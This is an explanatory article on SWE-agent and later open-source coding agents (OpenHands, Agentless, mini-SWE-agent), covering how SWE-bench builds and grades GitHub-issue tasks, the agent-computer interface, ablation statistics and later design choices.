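# SWE-agent and its open successors: language-model agents that fix GitHub issues

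## Fixing GitHub issues as a test for language models, up to early 2024

SWE-agent is an open-source program that lets a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, find and repair faults in real software. A group at Princeton University released it in 2024. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models need their own software interface, much as human programmers need good editors. Their system resolved 12.47% of the problems in the SWE-bench benchmark, up from the previous best of 3.8%. Other open programs for the same job followed, including OpenHands, Agentless and mini-SWE-agent. Their developers have mostly reported progress as SWE-bench scores, which are hard to interpret without knowing what the benchmark's tasks are and how it grades answers.

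### Issues, patches and tests

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A *repository* holds one project's files and the history of every change to them. When users find a bug or want a new feature, they post an *issue* describing it. A programmer with a fix submits it as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers merge into the code if they accept it. The changes take the form of a *patch*, a text file that lists which lines to delete and which to insert.

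A *unit test* is a small program that runs one piece of the software and checks the result against the right answer. A test for a calculator might add 2 and 2 and check for 4. Projects keep large collections of tests and rerun them after each change, because a fix in one place can easily break something elsewhere.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) built a benchmark from old pull requests. Coding benchmarks at the time mostly posed self-contained problems that could be solved in a few lines. A merged pull request provides a task closer to a programmer's daily work, with a real issue to fix, a large codebase, and tests that the original programmer wrote to confirm the fix. The same tests can check someone else's attempt.

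The group collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files, which left 11,407. Then they added each pull request's tests to the old code and ran them before and after applying the fix. They kept a pull request only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function that the original fix had created, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

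For each task, the model receives the issue text and the complete code as it stood before the fix. The text can include comments from the discussion, but only those that predate the first version of the fix. The model must return a patch and is never shown the tests. Finding the right place for the patch is a large part of the work, because the average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the typical fix changes about 15 lines in one function.

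To grade an answer, the benchmark's software restores the old code, adds the tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass after the original fix, so they check whether the patch deals with the issue. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the original fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and passes every test in both groups, but the patch need not resemble the original fix. A system's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

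### One task from report to verdict

Django is a toolkit for building websites, with a ready-made login form. In 2019 a user described a problem with that form on the project's forum, in *Possible AuthenticationForm Max Length Regression in Django 2.1?*. In version 2.0 the username box had the attribute `maxlength="254"`, which makes a browser stop accepting characters after the 254th, but the attribute was missing in version 2.1. The user's own site set the limit to six, so that people who started typing an email address would get stuck and realize they needed their six-character login.

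Mariusz Felisiak (2019), a Django developer, explained on the project's mailing list that the login form had once limited every username to 254 characters and now took the limit from each site's own user records. The newer code set that limit on the form's internal field but not on the text box on the web page. He opened a ticket on 17 September under the user name felixxm (2019), titled *AuthenticationForm's username field doesn't set maxlength HTML attribute*, and the project merged a fix by Sam Reynolds the next day. That fix, pull request 11790, became a SWE-bench task.

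EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic*, a documentation page for a benchmarking toolkit, contains the full task record. The model gets only the ticket's title, one sentence repeating it, a pointer to the change that caused the fault, and two links. The developers argued over where in the code the limit belonged, and one of them, Carlton Gibson, concluded that the matter was "significantly more complex than it at first appears". That discussion began after the pull request opened, so the model's input includes none of it.

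The merged fix replaces one line with three. The first new line works out the limit, falling back on 254 if the user records have none. The second sets it on the internal field, as the old code did. The third is the actual repair (the plus sign marks a line to insert):

```diff
+ self.fields['username'].widget.attrs['maxlength'] = username_max_length
```

It copies the limit to the "widget", Django's term for the box on the page. Django's published source code still contains all three new lines.

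Two tests have to change from failing to passing. One checks the default of 254, and the other checks that the form's limit matches the user records. Another 77 tests have to keep passing, including several for the forms that change a password. On the old code, a test that looks up the widget's limit fails because it finds none. With the merged fix, it finds 254, all 79 tests pass, and the task counts as resolved.

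Now take a different patch, *Restore maxlength attribute on AuthenticationForm username field*, which an unnamed programmer wrote from the same starting code. It matches the merged fix except for a comment and the end of the last line:

```diff
+ self.fields['username'].widget.attrs['maxlength'] = str(username_max_length)
```

The added `str()` converts the number into text. The browser receives the same page, and the patch fixes the user's complaint. But the hidden test compares the stored value with the number 254, which Python does not treat as equal to the text "254". The test would fail, and SWE-bench would record the task as unresolved. Nothing in the issue indicates that the limit has to be a number. The programmer also wrote new tests for this patch, but they check for text, so they would not have revealed the problem.

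### The full set, Lite and Verified

Researchers report results on three versions of the benchmark, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version it refers to. SWE-bench's website dates the full set of 2,294 tasks to October 2023. SWE-bench Lite followed in March 2024 with 300 tasks. Running a model on the full set takes a lot of time and money, and early scores were so low that Jimenez and colleagues worried they would discourage newcomers. For Lite they picked more self-contained tasks, mainly bug fixes.

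SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, is a set of 500 tasks screened to remove those that no one could fairly solve. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. A serious objection from any one reviewer was enough to exclude a task, and OpenAI accepted that this rule would also remove some good tasks. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. In all, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks.

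Scores depend heavily on the version used. With the best open software then available, OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified. Easier tasks may explain part of the jump, but OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of similar difficulty, which is consistent with the screening having removed impossible ones. The screening did not remove every quirk, since the Django task is among the 500. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the whole set "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

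### Keyword search and a single attempt

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, its *context window*, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model in early 2024, had a window of 128,000 tokens, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had 200,000. A repository of 438,000 lines is far too big for either, so something has to choose which files the model reads.

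For their first experiments, Jimenez and colleagues chose files using BM25, a standard search-engine formula. It ranked files by the words they shared with the issue, giving rare words more weight. The program took files from the top of the ranking until it reached a set number of tokens, then added instructions and an example of a patch. The model had one attempt to write its own patch, in a single reply.

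In the 2023 experiments, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full set. The newer models of early 2024 did not do much better. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of the full set and 2.67% of Lite, while Claude 3 Opus resolved 3.79% and 4.33%.

Poor search explains some of this. With room for 27,000 tokens of code, BM25 found none of the files that the original fix had changed in almost half of the tasks. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens brought in many more of the right files, but Claude 2's resolve rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. The extra code seems to have made the faulty lines harder for the model to find.

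Language models failed to resolve most issues even when they didn't have to search for the relevant code. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of issues when it was given exactly the files that the original fix had changed, which no one would know in advance. Claude 3 Opus had even more help in a further experiment, which cut those files down to the lines around the original edits, but it still resolved only 9.39%.

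Having only one attempt also limited the models. With BM25 choosing the files, GPT-4 Turbo produced a patch that could be applied in only about 27% of the full set's tasks, and Claude 3 Opus in about 47%. A programmer whose patch does not apply gets an error message and corrects the file, but these models got no message and no second try. They also could not run the code to see whether a change worked. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, in which a model they had trained edited the correct function but made it behave as though a certain setting were always on. Running Sphinx once with the setting off would have exposed the mistake.

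### Letting the model act in steps

The alternative is to let the model work as an *agent*, in repeated steps. At each step the model writes a short thought about what to do next, followed by a command. The computer runs the command, and the model reads the result before the next step. Yang and colleagues took their version of this loop from ReAct, an earlier method for language models.

On the Django task, an agent might search the repository for `AuthenticationForm` and open the file that defines it. It could then print the login form with a few lines of Python, see that `maxlength` is missing, edit the code, and print the form again to check. If the first file was the wrong one, the agent could open another, which a model limited to the files BM25 selected could not do.

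A language model only produces text, so it needs another program, called the *harness*, to carry out its commands. The harness runs the loop, supplies the tools and selects what text goes into the context window at each step. Selecting the text is difficult because every file the model opens and every error message takes up space. Yang and colleagues found that many models' windows were too small for this work, including Llama 3's window of 8,000 tokens.

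The SWE-agent team compared its system with a simple agent adapted from InterCode, a 2023 framework for testing models on interactive coding. This *shell-only agent* can use only the Linux shell, the standard text interface for controlling a computer, where `ls` lists files, `cat` prints a file and `grep` searches for text. The model works on the repository with such commands, and the harness builds the patch from the final state of the code.

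On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 11.00% of the tasks as a shell-only agent, compared with 2.67% in a single attempt with BM25 retrieval. Part of the gain came from a demonstration of a solved task in the agent's instructions, without which the agent resolved 7.33%. The agent cost an average of $1.46 per resolved task, compared with $0.13 for the single attempt with retrieval.

Yang and colleagues thought the shell was now holding the model back. It has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it gives no warning when an edit breaks the code. For SWE-agent, they kept the shell and built a new set of commands on top of it.

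## SWE-agent in 2024: the interface and the experiments that tested it

Most human programmers use an editor that marks their mistakes as they type and jumps to any function they click on, and they rarely work in a bare shell. Yang and colleagues argued that language models are a new kind of software user, with their own needs and abilities. They used the term *agent-computer interface* (ACI) for the commands a model can use and the form in which it sees the results.

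An editor made for people would not suit a model, partly because the models of early 2024 could not work directly with graphical programs. People can also skim past text they don't need, but a model has to use computation on every token in its context window, and irrelevant text can make its work worse.

The team left the model itself unchanged and worked only on the interface. They read through the agent's attempts at practice tasks, looked for what had gone wrong, and compared settings such as the number of lines on view. They drew four principles from this work:

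- Commands should be simple. Many shell commands have dozens of options, and a model makes better use of a command with few options and short documentation.
- Commands should be compact, so that a common operation such as an edit takes one step instead of several.
- Feedback should be informative but concise. After an edit, the agent should see the new code without a page of other output.
- Guardrails should catch common mistakes before the agent builds on them.

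*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) extends the idea of models as users by proposing to redesign software so that machines can call it directly. This would make interfaces like SWE-agent's a transitional step. SWE-agent only added a thin layer over ordinary repositories and the Linux shell.

### Searching, reading and editing

SWE-agent has three search commands. `find_file` looks for a file by name, `search_dir` looks for a term in every file of a directory, and `search_file` looks for a term in one file. If a search finds more than 50 results, the agent gets none of them, only a request to narrow the search. This happened on a task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, when the agent searched the whole repository for "Derivative". It later found the definition by guessing the right file and searching it for `class Derivative`.

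The `open` command displays a file 100 lines at a time, with line numbers, the file's length, and the number of lines above and below those shown. The agent can scroll or use `goto` to jump to a line. In the plain shell, `cat` prints the entire file, which can fill much of the context window. To read a file in portions there, the model has to work out a new range of lines for every command.

The `edit` command relies on those line numbers. In another SymPy example, the agent has opened a 3,093-line file that deals with equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. Lines 404 to 406 cover equations of degree above three, and the agent writes that the code should also check that all the powers are the same. Its command starts with `edit 404:407`, the range of lines to replace. The new line 404 keeps the condition on the degree and adds `len(set(k.exp[k.is_Pow])) == 1`. The rest of the command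 repeats the remaining code and ends with `end_of_edit`. The viewer then displays the updated file, so the agent can check the change without another command. With only the shell, an agent would usually have to rewrite the whole file or use `sed`, a text-replacement program that is awkward for multi-line changes and doesn't show what it changed.

### Edits that the linter rejects

After each edit, SWE-agent runs a *linter*, a program that looks for errors in code without running it. SWE-agent's linter checks for a few faults, including bad indentation and names that the code uses but never defines. If an edit introduces such a fault, SWE-agent undoes the edit and prompts the agent to try again.

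One rejected edit comes from pvlib, a library that simulates solar power systems. The agent rewrote the opening lines of the function `basic_chain` and left out one of its inputs, `orientation_strategy`. Code further down still used that input, so the linter reported an undefined name. The agent then received the error, a view of the code as the edit would have left it, and the original code. Yang and colleagues had tried shorter messages, but agents repeated the same command more often without the view of the failed edit, and without the original code they sometimes wrote their next edit as if the rejected one had been applied.

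The agent may have meant to remove the input, in which case the linter hindered it. The linter would have let it delete every use of `orientation_strategy` in the function before deleting the input itself, but not after. One large edit would also have passed, but the function was too long to fit in the viewer. The linter therefore forces some edits into a particular order, even when the finished change would be correct. It was more useful on a Django task, where it flagged two functions that the agent had used without importing them. The agent's next edit added the import.

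### What the model sees at each step

The model's input begins with instructions, documentation for the commands, a demonstration of a solved task and the issue. It also includes tips that the team wrote after reading failed attempts, such as a warning that a failed command will fail again unless the agent changes it. If a reply does not consist of one thought and one command, the harness sends an error message and prompts the model for another reply.

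The harness keeps only the last five results in full. It replaces each older one with a single line, such as "Old output omitted (101 lines)", but keeps the agent's earlier thoughts and commands. This leaves room for more steps and removes outdated copies of files that the agent has since changed. When a command printed nothing, agents often ran more commands to check whether it had worked, so the harness now reports that the command ran successfully without output.

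### Results with GPT-4 Turbo

SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks in the full set (12.47%) and 54 of the 300 in Lite (18.0%). The team capped spending at $4 a task. When a run reached the cap, the harness submitted whatever edits the agent had made. Resolved tasks cost an average of $1.59 on the full set and $1.67 on Lite.

The shell-only agent is a better comparison for judging the interface than the single attempt with retrieval, in which the model cannot run commands. Yang and colleagues write that SWE-agent gained 10.7 percentage points over the shell, but that figure compares SWE-agent given a demonstration with the shell-only agent given none, which scored 7.33%. When both have a demonstration, the shell-only agent scores 11.0% and the gain is 7.0 points, or 21 more tasks out of 300. When neither has one, SWE-agent scores 16.3% and the gain is 9.0 points. The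 paper also reports a 64% relative increase, which is calculated from the 11.0% score. All of these comparisons come from Lite, as the team did not report a shell-only result for the full set.

SWE-agent also fixed 87.7% of the Python programs in HumanEvalFix, a set of short programs that each contain a bug, compared with 47.0% for GPT-4 in earlier work. These tasks don't require searching a repository, so much of the improvement may come from being able to run the code and try again, which a plain shell also allows.

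### Which parts of the interface mattered

The team ran *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to measure its effect. These used GPT-4 Turbo on Lite, where the complete system scored 18.0%.

A score from 300 tasks is an estimate, because a different 300 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error of a resolve rate *p* on *n* tasks, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 18% on 300 tasks, that is √(0.18 × 0.82/300), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, from 13.7% to 22.3%.

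The difference between two scores has a larger standard error than either score, because both are uncertain. For SWE-agent and the shell-only agent, it is √(2.22² + 1.81²), or about 2.9 points. The gap of 7.0 points is 2.4 times as large, and chance alone seldom produces a gap of more than two standard errors. The last column below gives this ratio for each ablation.

| Version tested on Lite | Resolve rate | Drop from 18.0% (points) | Drop in standard errors |
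|---|---|---|---|
| No edit command | 10.3% | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Shell-only agent | 11.0% | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Search results one by one | 12.0% | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Viewer displays whole file | 12.7% | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Viewer displays 30 lines | 14.3% | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| No linter | 15.0% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Full history of results | 15.0% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| No special search commands | 15.7% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | 1.7 | 0.5 |

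The edit command has the best evidence. Without it, SWE-agent did about as badly as the shell-only agent, even though it still had the special search commands and the file viewer. One-by-one search also lowered the score, by barely enough to count as clear harm by this measure. Agents using it stepped from one match to the next, as in a text editor, and tended to go through every match, which used up their budget or their context window. The score was even lower than with no special search commands, but that 3.7-point difference could be chance.

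The evidence that the linter helps is weaker than SWE-agent's documentation suggests. Removing it lowered the score by only 3.0 points, or nine tasks, which is no more than one standard error. Princeton NLP's *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)*, a page of that documentation, lists the linter among the features that the team found "immensely helpful".

These calculations treat each score as if it came from a separate set of tasks, but every version attempted the same 300. A paired test would be more precise because it compares two versions task by task, so tasks that both resolve or both fail add no noise to the difference. The team's repeat runs allow a rough estimate of the gain in precision. Across six runs of the complete system, one run resolved 17.94% of Lite on average, while 23.89% of tasks were resolved by at least one of two runs. Two runs of the same agent therefore have different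 outcomes on about 12% of tasks, or 36 out of 300. With 36 such tasks, the standard error of a paired difference is √36/300, or 2.0 points, compared with 3.1 for the unpaired calculation. By that standard, the whole-file viewer probably did hurt performance, but drops of 3.7 points or less remain uncertain.

Repeating each ablation would also have helped. The six runs of the complete system all scored between 17.33% and 18.67%, but other agents have varied more. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between an agent's best and worst runs. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing the results and averaging over repeated runs can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected.

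Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested the shortened history more thoroughly in *The Complexity Trap*. They ran SWE-agent on Verified with five newer model setups, keeping either all results or only the last ten. Keeping only ten roughly halved the cost in four of the five setups. The resolve rate changed significantly in only one setup, where it fell from 40.4% to 36.4%. The main benefit of dropping old results therefore seems to be lower cost.

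### How the agent worked and where it failed

The team also studied the agent's *trajectories*, the full records of its thoughts, commands and results on each task. A typical success involved Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The library was turning the command `b'GET'` into the text `"b'GET'"`, which web servers did not recognize. The agent found the right file, searched it for the function named in the issue, jumped to line 428 and added a conversion. It then wrote and ran a small script that made a web request, saw that the request succeeded, deleted the script and submitted the patch. This took ten commands. The patch passed the tests, but the original programmer's fix had used a conversion function that the library already contained.

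In most successful runs, the agent began by writing a script to reproduce the bug. It then located the faulty code and alternated between editing and rerunning. Yang and colleagues say this pattern emerges when models have a good interface, but the first tip in the agent's instructions was to reproduce the bug, fix it and run the script again. The pattern may be due as much to that tip as to the interface.

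Editing remained difficult. The linter rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of trajectories on the full set. An agent that started to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually making a valid change, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one rejection. Part of the drop may occur because harder edits are more likely to fail on both the first try and the second.

The special commands also had faults. On a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the agent searched for the text `--notes`. The search command passed this to `grep`, which treated it as an unknown option and printed an error. The agent worked out the cause but then issued the same command again. On the third try, it searched for `notes` and found the file.

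Successful runs were usually short, with a median of 12 steps and a cost of $1.21. Unsuccessful ones averaged 21 steps and $2.52. On the SymPy task about derivatives, the agent found the right class but then scrolled through it one screen at a time until it reached the cost limit. The team suspected that a larger budget would not help much, since 93% of the resolved tasks had ended before reaching the limit.

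The SWE-agent team had GPT-4o sort 248 unsuccessful trajectories on SWE-bench Lite into nine categories of failure. It classified 52.0% as ending in a fix that was wrong or too narrow, and 23.4% as getting stuck in a series of failed edits. These percentages are approximate, because the team checked GPT-4o's labels against their own on only 15 trajectories, with 87% agreement. Still, the results suggest that about half of the failures came from the agent's understanding of the problem, which better commands would do little to improve. The same team later built an agent that uses only a plain shell.

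### A second model, old issues and weak tests

The team had designed the interface around GPT-4 Turbo, so they also tried it with Claude 3 Opus. That model resolved 10.46% of the full set and 13.0% of Lite, about three times its scores from a single attempt with retrieval. The commands clearly worked with another company's model. The team reported no shell-only result for Claude, so it is unknown whether the commands gave it an advantage over the shell.

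Another concern was that GPT-4 Turbo might have seen the original fixes during training, since they had been on GitHub for years. The team checked for this by grouping the Lite tasks by year. SWE-agent resolved 17.1% of those from before 2020, 10.6% of those from 2020, and between 21% and 24% in each of the next three years. Older issues were evidently no easier, but this was a weak test for memorization because nearly all of the tasks were old enough for the model to have seen. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, found that more than 94% of SWE-bench's issues predate the training cutoffs of the models they studied. They collected newer issues, left out any that contained the solution, and found that SWE-agent with GPT-4 resolved only 0.55% of them. The lower rate could be partly due to harder tasks.

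Aleithan and colleagues also compared 251 of SWE-agent's successful patches with the original fixes. In 82 cases, the issue or its comments had spelled out the solution. Another 78 patches were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place but still passed the tests. Excluding both groups lowers the resolve rate on the full set from 12.47% to 3.97%. Excluding the first group may be too strict, since a programmer would also use a solution posted in the issue. Removing only the 78 faulty patches leaves about 7.5%. Weak tests and posted solutions would also help a shell-only agent, so they cast more doubt on the 12.47% than on SWE-agent's lead over such an agent.

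## OpenHands, Agentless and mini-SWE-agent: later open designs, 2024–2026

SWE-agent let the model choose every step but gave it specially built commands. Other open-source developers soon made different choices about how much software to put around the model. OpenHands had the model write its actions as code, while Agentless set the steps in advance. In 2025, SWE-agent's own developers released mini-SWE-agent, which gave the model little more than a plain shell.

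### OpenHands and actions written as code

In March 2024 the company Cognition announced Devin, a commercial AI programmer that plans a job and carries it out with a file editor, a terminal and a web search engine. The same month, programmers and researchers started an open alternative called OpenDevin, which they later renamed OpenHands. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *OpenHands*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025.

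The default OpenHands agent follows an approach called CodeAct, in which every action is code, written as shell commands, Python, or instructions for a web browser. Many other agents pick from a fixed list of tools, but a CodeAct agent can write a function when it lacks a tool. It can also combine several operations in one action, such as a loop over 20 files.

The OpenHands developers adapted SWE-agent's editing and scrolling commands into Python functions that the agent can call from its own code. They added such functions only for tasks that a model could not easily program itself, or that needed a second model, such as one that transcribes speech.

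Every action, result and user message goes into a chronological record, the *event stream*. The actions run in a *container*, a Linux system isolated from the rest of the user's computer except for a shared folder of project files.

Suppose an agent on the Django task has to find the login form. OpenHands turns the event stream into messages for the model, which replies with `grep -rn "class AuthenticationForm" django/`. The harness labels this shell command `CmdRunAction` and sends it to a small server inside the container. The server runs the command in a shell and returns the output, which includes the file and line number. The harness adds this output to the event stream as an *observation*, and the model reads it at the next step. In the same way, the server passes Python code to an interactive Python session and browser instructions to Chromium.

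In the 2024 tests, OpenHands resolved 22.0% of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4o, at an average cost of $1.72 a task, and 26.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $1.10. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists SWE-agent at 18.3% and 23.0% with the same two models. Each gap is about one standard error, so these scores do not show that either harness was better. OpenHands did handle a wider range of tasks, since the same agent, with the same instructions, could also browse websites and answer science questions.

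### Agentless: fixed steps and many patches

Xia and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, questioned whether a model should choose its own steps. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, and an early mistake could mislead it for the rest of the run. Models were also poor at recognizing when feedback was irrelevant or wrong. In Agentless, the model answers a fixed series of questions in an order set by ordinary code.

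The program first locates the fault. The model reads a tree of the repository's file and folder names and picks the most suspicious files. A second search compares the issue with pieces of code using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The program combines the two results and keeps three files. The model then reads an outline of each file, mainly the headers of its classes and functions, and selects the relevant classes and functions. It reads their full code and chooses where to edit. The program repeats this last choice four times to improve the odds of finding the right place.

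The model writes ten patches for each of the four sets of locations. It writes each edit as a passage to find and the text to replace it with, so it does not have to rewrite whole files. The program then has to pick one of the 40 candidate patches.

To help choose a patch, the model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program discards any test that does not show the bug on the old code and keeps the most common of the remaining tests. It then runs the project's existing tests on all the patches and keeps the patches that break the fewest. If any of these also pass the new test, it drops the others. It submits the patch that occurs most often among those left, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.

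The new tests were often wrong. Agentless produced a test that seemed to reproduce the bug for 213 of the 300 Lite tasks, but only 94 of those tests passed with the original programmer's fix applied. When no patch passes the new test, Agentless relies on the existing tests alone.

Agentless with GPT-4o resolved 96 of the 300 tasks (32.0%) at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent with the same model resolved 18.3% at $2.53. The 13.7-point gap is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Some commercial systems scored higher, up to 43%, but their developers had not released the code. OpenAI chose Agentless to demonstrate GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, where it produced the 33.2% score.

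Agentless's result showed that a model could do well on the benchmark in 2024 without directing its own work. It is weaker evidence that letting a model direct its work lowered its score, because Agentless chose from 40 patches while SWE-agent submitted the result of a single run. The extra attempts may explain part of Agentless's lead.

Agentless's advantage also did not last. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) lists Agentless at 50.8% of Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenHands at 53.0%, though both the programs and the models changed between entries. OpenHands' score on Lite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had risen from 26.0% to 41.7%.

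### SWE-agent 1.0 and training on artificial bugs

SWE-agent's developers made its harness more flexible. The February release notes for version 1.0 (SWE-agent, 2025) describe commands packaged in "tool bundles" that users can swap. Users could also run many tasks in parallel on cloud computers, or try several models and settings on one issue and keep the best result. In March, SWE-bench announced version 1.0 as the best open-source system on Lite. SWE-agent reached 48.0% on Lite and 58.2% on Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much newer model than GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the new harness.

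The group then turned to training models, which requires many tasks with working tests. SWE-bench's method yields few of them, since most pull requests fail its filters. SWE-smith, released in May 2025, instead creates tasks by breaking the code in a repository whose tests mostly pass.

A language model creates some of the bugs by inserting a mistake into a function, rewriting a function from its description, or undoing an old pull request. Others come from mechanical changes, such as deleting a loop. The program keeps a change only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. It can combine several bugs into a harder task. A model then writes an issue describing the problem.

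This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories, for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one author's time. The team left out the 12 repositories used in SWE-bench so that a model trained on these tasks would not be tested on the same projects.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in SWE-agent, attempted 8,686 of the tasks. The team selected 5,016 successful trajectories and used them to train Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. Its resolve rate on Verified rose by 33.4 points to 40.2%. By comparison, SWE-agent's special commands had raised GPT-4 Turbo's resolve rate on Lite by 7.0 points over the shell. The models and task sets differ, but these results suggest that training a model to work as an agent could matter far more than the choice of commands.

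Even mechanical bugs were useful for training. In a smaller experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 8.6% when trained on trajectories from these bugs, 9.2% when trained on those from reversed pull requests, and 5.7% when trained on those from bugs that a model had inserted on request.

### mini-SWE-agent's loop

In July 2025 the developers of SWE-agent released mini-SWE-agent. They wanted to know how simple an agent could be and still score close to the best systems. Gulati, in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, reproduces the main loop of version 1, which works roughly as follows:

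```text
history = [instructions, task]

repeat:
    if the run has reached its cost or step limit: stop
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply does not contain exactly one command:
        add an error message to history
        start the next step
    output = run the command in a new shell
    if the command took too long:
        add an error message to history
        start the next step
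    if output begins with the completion phrase: stop
    add output to history
```

In Gulati's example, the agent must find the starting number up to a million that gives the longest Collatz sequence. Each step of the sequence halves an even number, or triples an odd one and adds one, until it reaches 1. The agent lists the files, searches them for existing code, then writes and runs a Python script, which gives the answer 837,799. Its fourth command prints the completion phrase.

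The agent has one tool, the Linux shell bash. Nothing else needs installing in the container, and version 1 works with any model that can write a command in its reply. The agent lacks SWE-agent's editor and linter, so it needs another command to check an edit, and nothing automatically reverses an edit that breaks the file. Its instructions cover some of what the old interface did, with examples of `sed` edits and a command that displays selected lines with their numbers.

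mini-SWE-agent runs each command in a new process, whereas most earlier agents kept one shell open throughout a task. According to its *FAQ*, the harness could not reliably tell when a command in an open shell had finished, and a bad command could kill the shell or corrupt later output. Separate processes avoid these problems and make it easy to move the agent into a container. However, a directory change does not carry over to the next command, so the agent has to begin each command with something like `cd /path/to/project &&`, which Claude models often do without instructions.

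The agent only adds to its history, so the saved trajectory is exactly what the model received. This makes failures easier to investigate and the trajectories easier to use for training. But every old result stays in the context window, so the model has to process a longer input at each step. Lindenbauer and colleagues' tests of trimmed histories suggest that keeping the full history can be expensive.

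In version 1, the harness looked for a command inside the model's ordinary text. Version 2 uses *tool calling*, in which the model returns the command in a structured form that its provider's software recognizes. Bash is still the only tool. Version 2 also no longer sets the model's temperature, which controls how much its replies vary. Version 1 had set it to zero where possible. The SWE-bench website warns that results from the two versions may not be comparable.

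The developers now recommend the smaller program, mini-SWE-agent, to most people as the "default choice" on its description page, *Mini SWE Agent*. They also recommend it for training, where a model might otherwise become too dependent on one harness. They still suggest SWE-agent for experiments with different tools or different ways of trimming the history.

### What the launch result showed

At its launch, mini-SWE-agent resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4. Its developers said more elaborate agents resolved about 70%. A five-point gap between two scores on 500 tasks is about 1.7 standard errors, so the more elaborate agents probably had some advantage, but its size is uncertain.

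The gap between 65% and 70% is not much smaller in percentage points than SWE-agent's gain over the shell in 2024. But it is a relative improvement of only 8%, compared with 64% for the earlier gain. A plain shell had become enough for most of the tasks that any of these agents could resolve.

The developers attribute this to AI companies having since trained their models to act as agents. Much of SWE-agent's design compensated for mistakes that early 2024 models tended to make, such as repeating failed commands. The SWE-smith experiment supports this explanation, since training on agent trajectories alone greatly improved a model's score. But newer models are also better at programming in general, and the launch result does not show how much each cause contributed.

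The developers also advertised that the agent took only 100 lines of Python. That figure covers the agent class, which contains the loop. It excludes the code that runs commands, connects to models and starts the program, as well as the package's benchmark scripts and trajectory browser. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the total at about 9,000 lines.

### OpenHands as a foundation for other agents

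OpenHands instead became a product that people could use through a website, a command line or GitHub. By April 2026, it reported more than five million downloads. This growth had made the original code hard to maintain. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete redesign of the agent software as a toolkit for building other agents.

In the old version, the agent and its container ran as separate processes. If one crashed while the other continued, the session could become corrupted. The settings had also spread across more than 140 fields and 2,800 lines of code. The new version runs the agent and its tools in one process, and the container is optional.

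The event stream became a permanent log. The harness saves each event to disk as it happens, so it can rebuild an interrupted session by replaying the log. When the history grows too long, the model receives a summary of the older events, but the log keeps the originals. The model now acts by filling in the inputs of a defined tool, and the harness checks those inputs before running the tool. The model can still run shell commands through one of these tools. The harness can also have a model rate each action's risk, and then wait for the user's approval before running a dangerous one.

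For 15 days the developers ran the old and redesigned versions of OpenHands side by side for real users. Failures caused by OpenHands itself fell from 78.0 to 30.0 per thousand conversations. Most of the old failures came from communication between separate processes, which the redesign had removed. The improvement in reliability did not affect its SWE-bench Verified score. With Claude Sonnet 4, both versions resolved 68.0% of the issues, only three points above mini-SWE-agent's launch score.

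The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 did score higher in the redesigned version, at 72.8% compared with 64.6% in the old one. The developers attribute this to support for *extended thinking*, in which the model reasons at length before acting. The old version did not support it.

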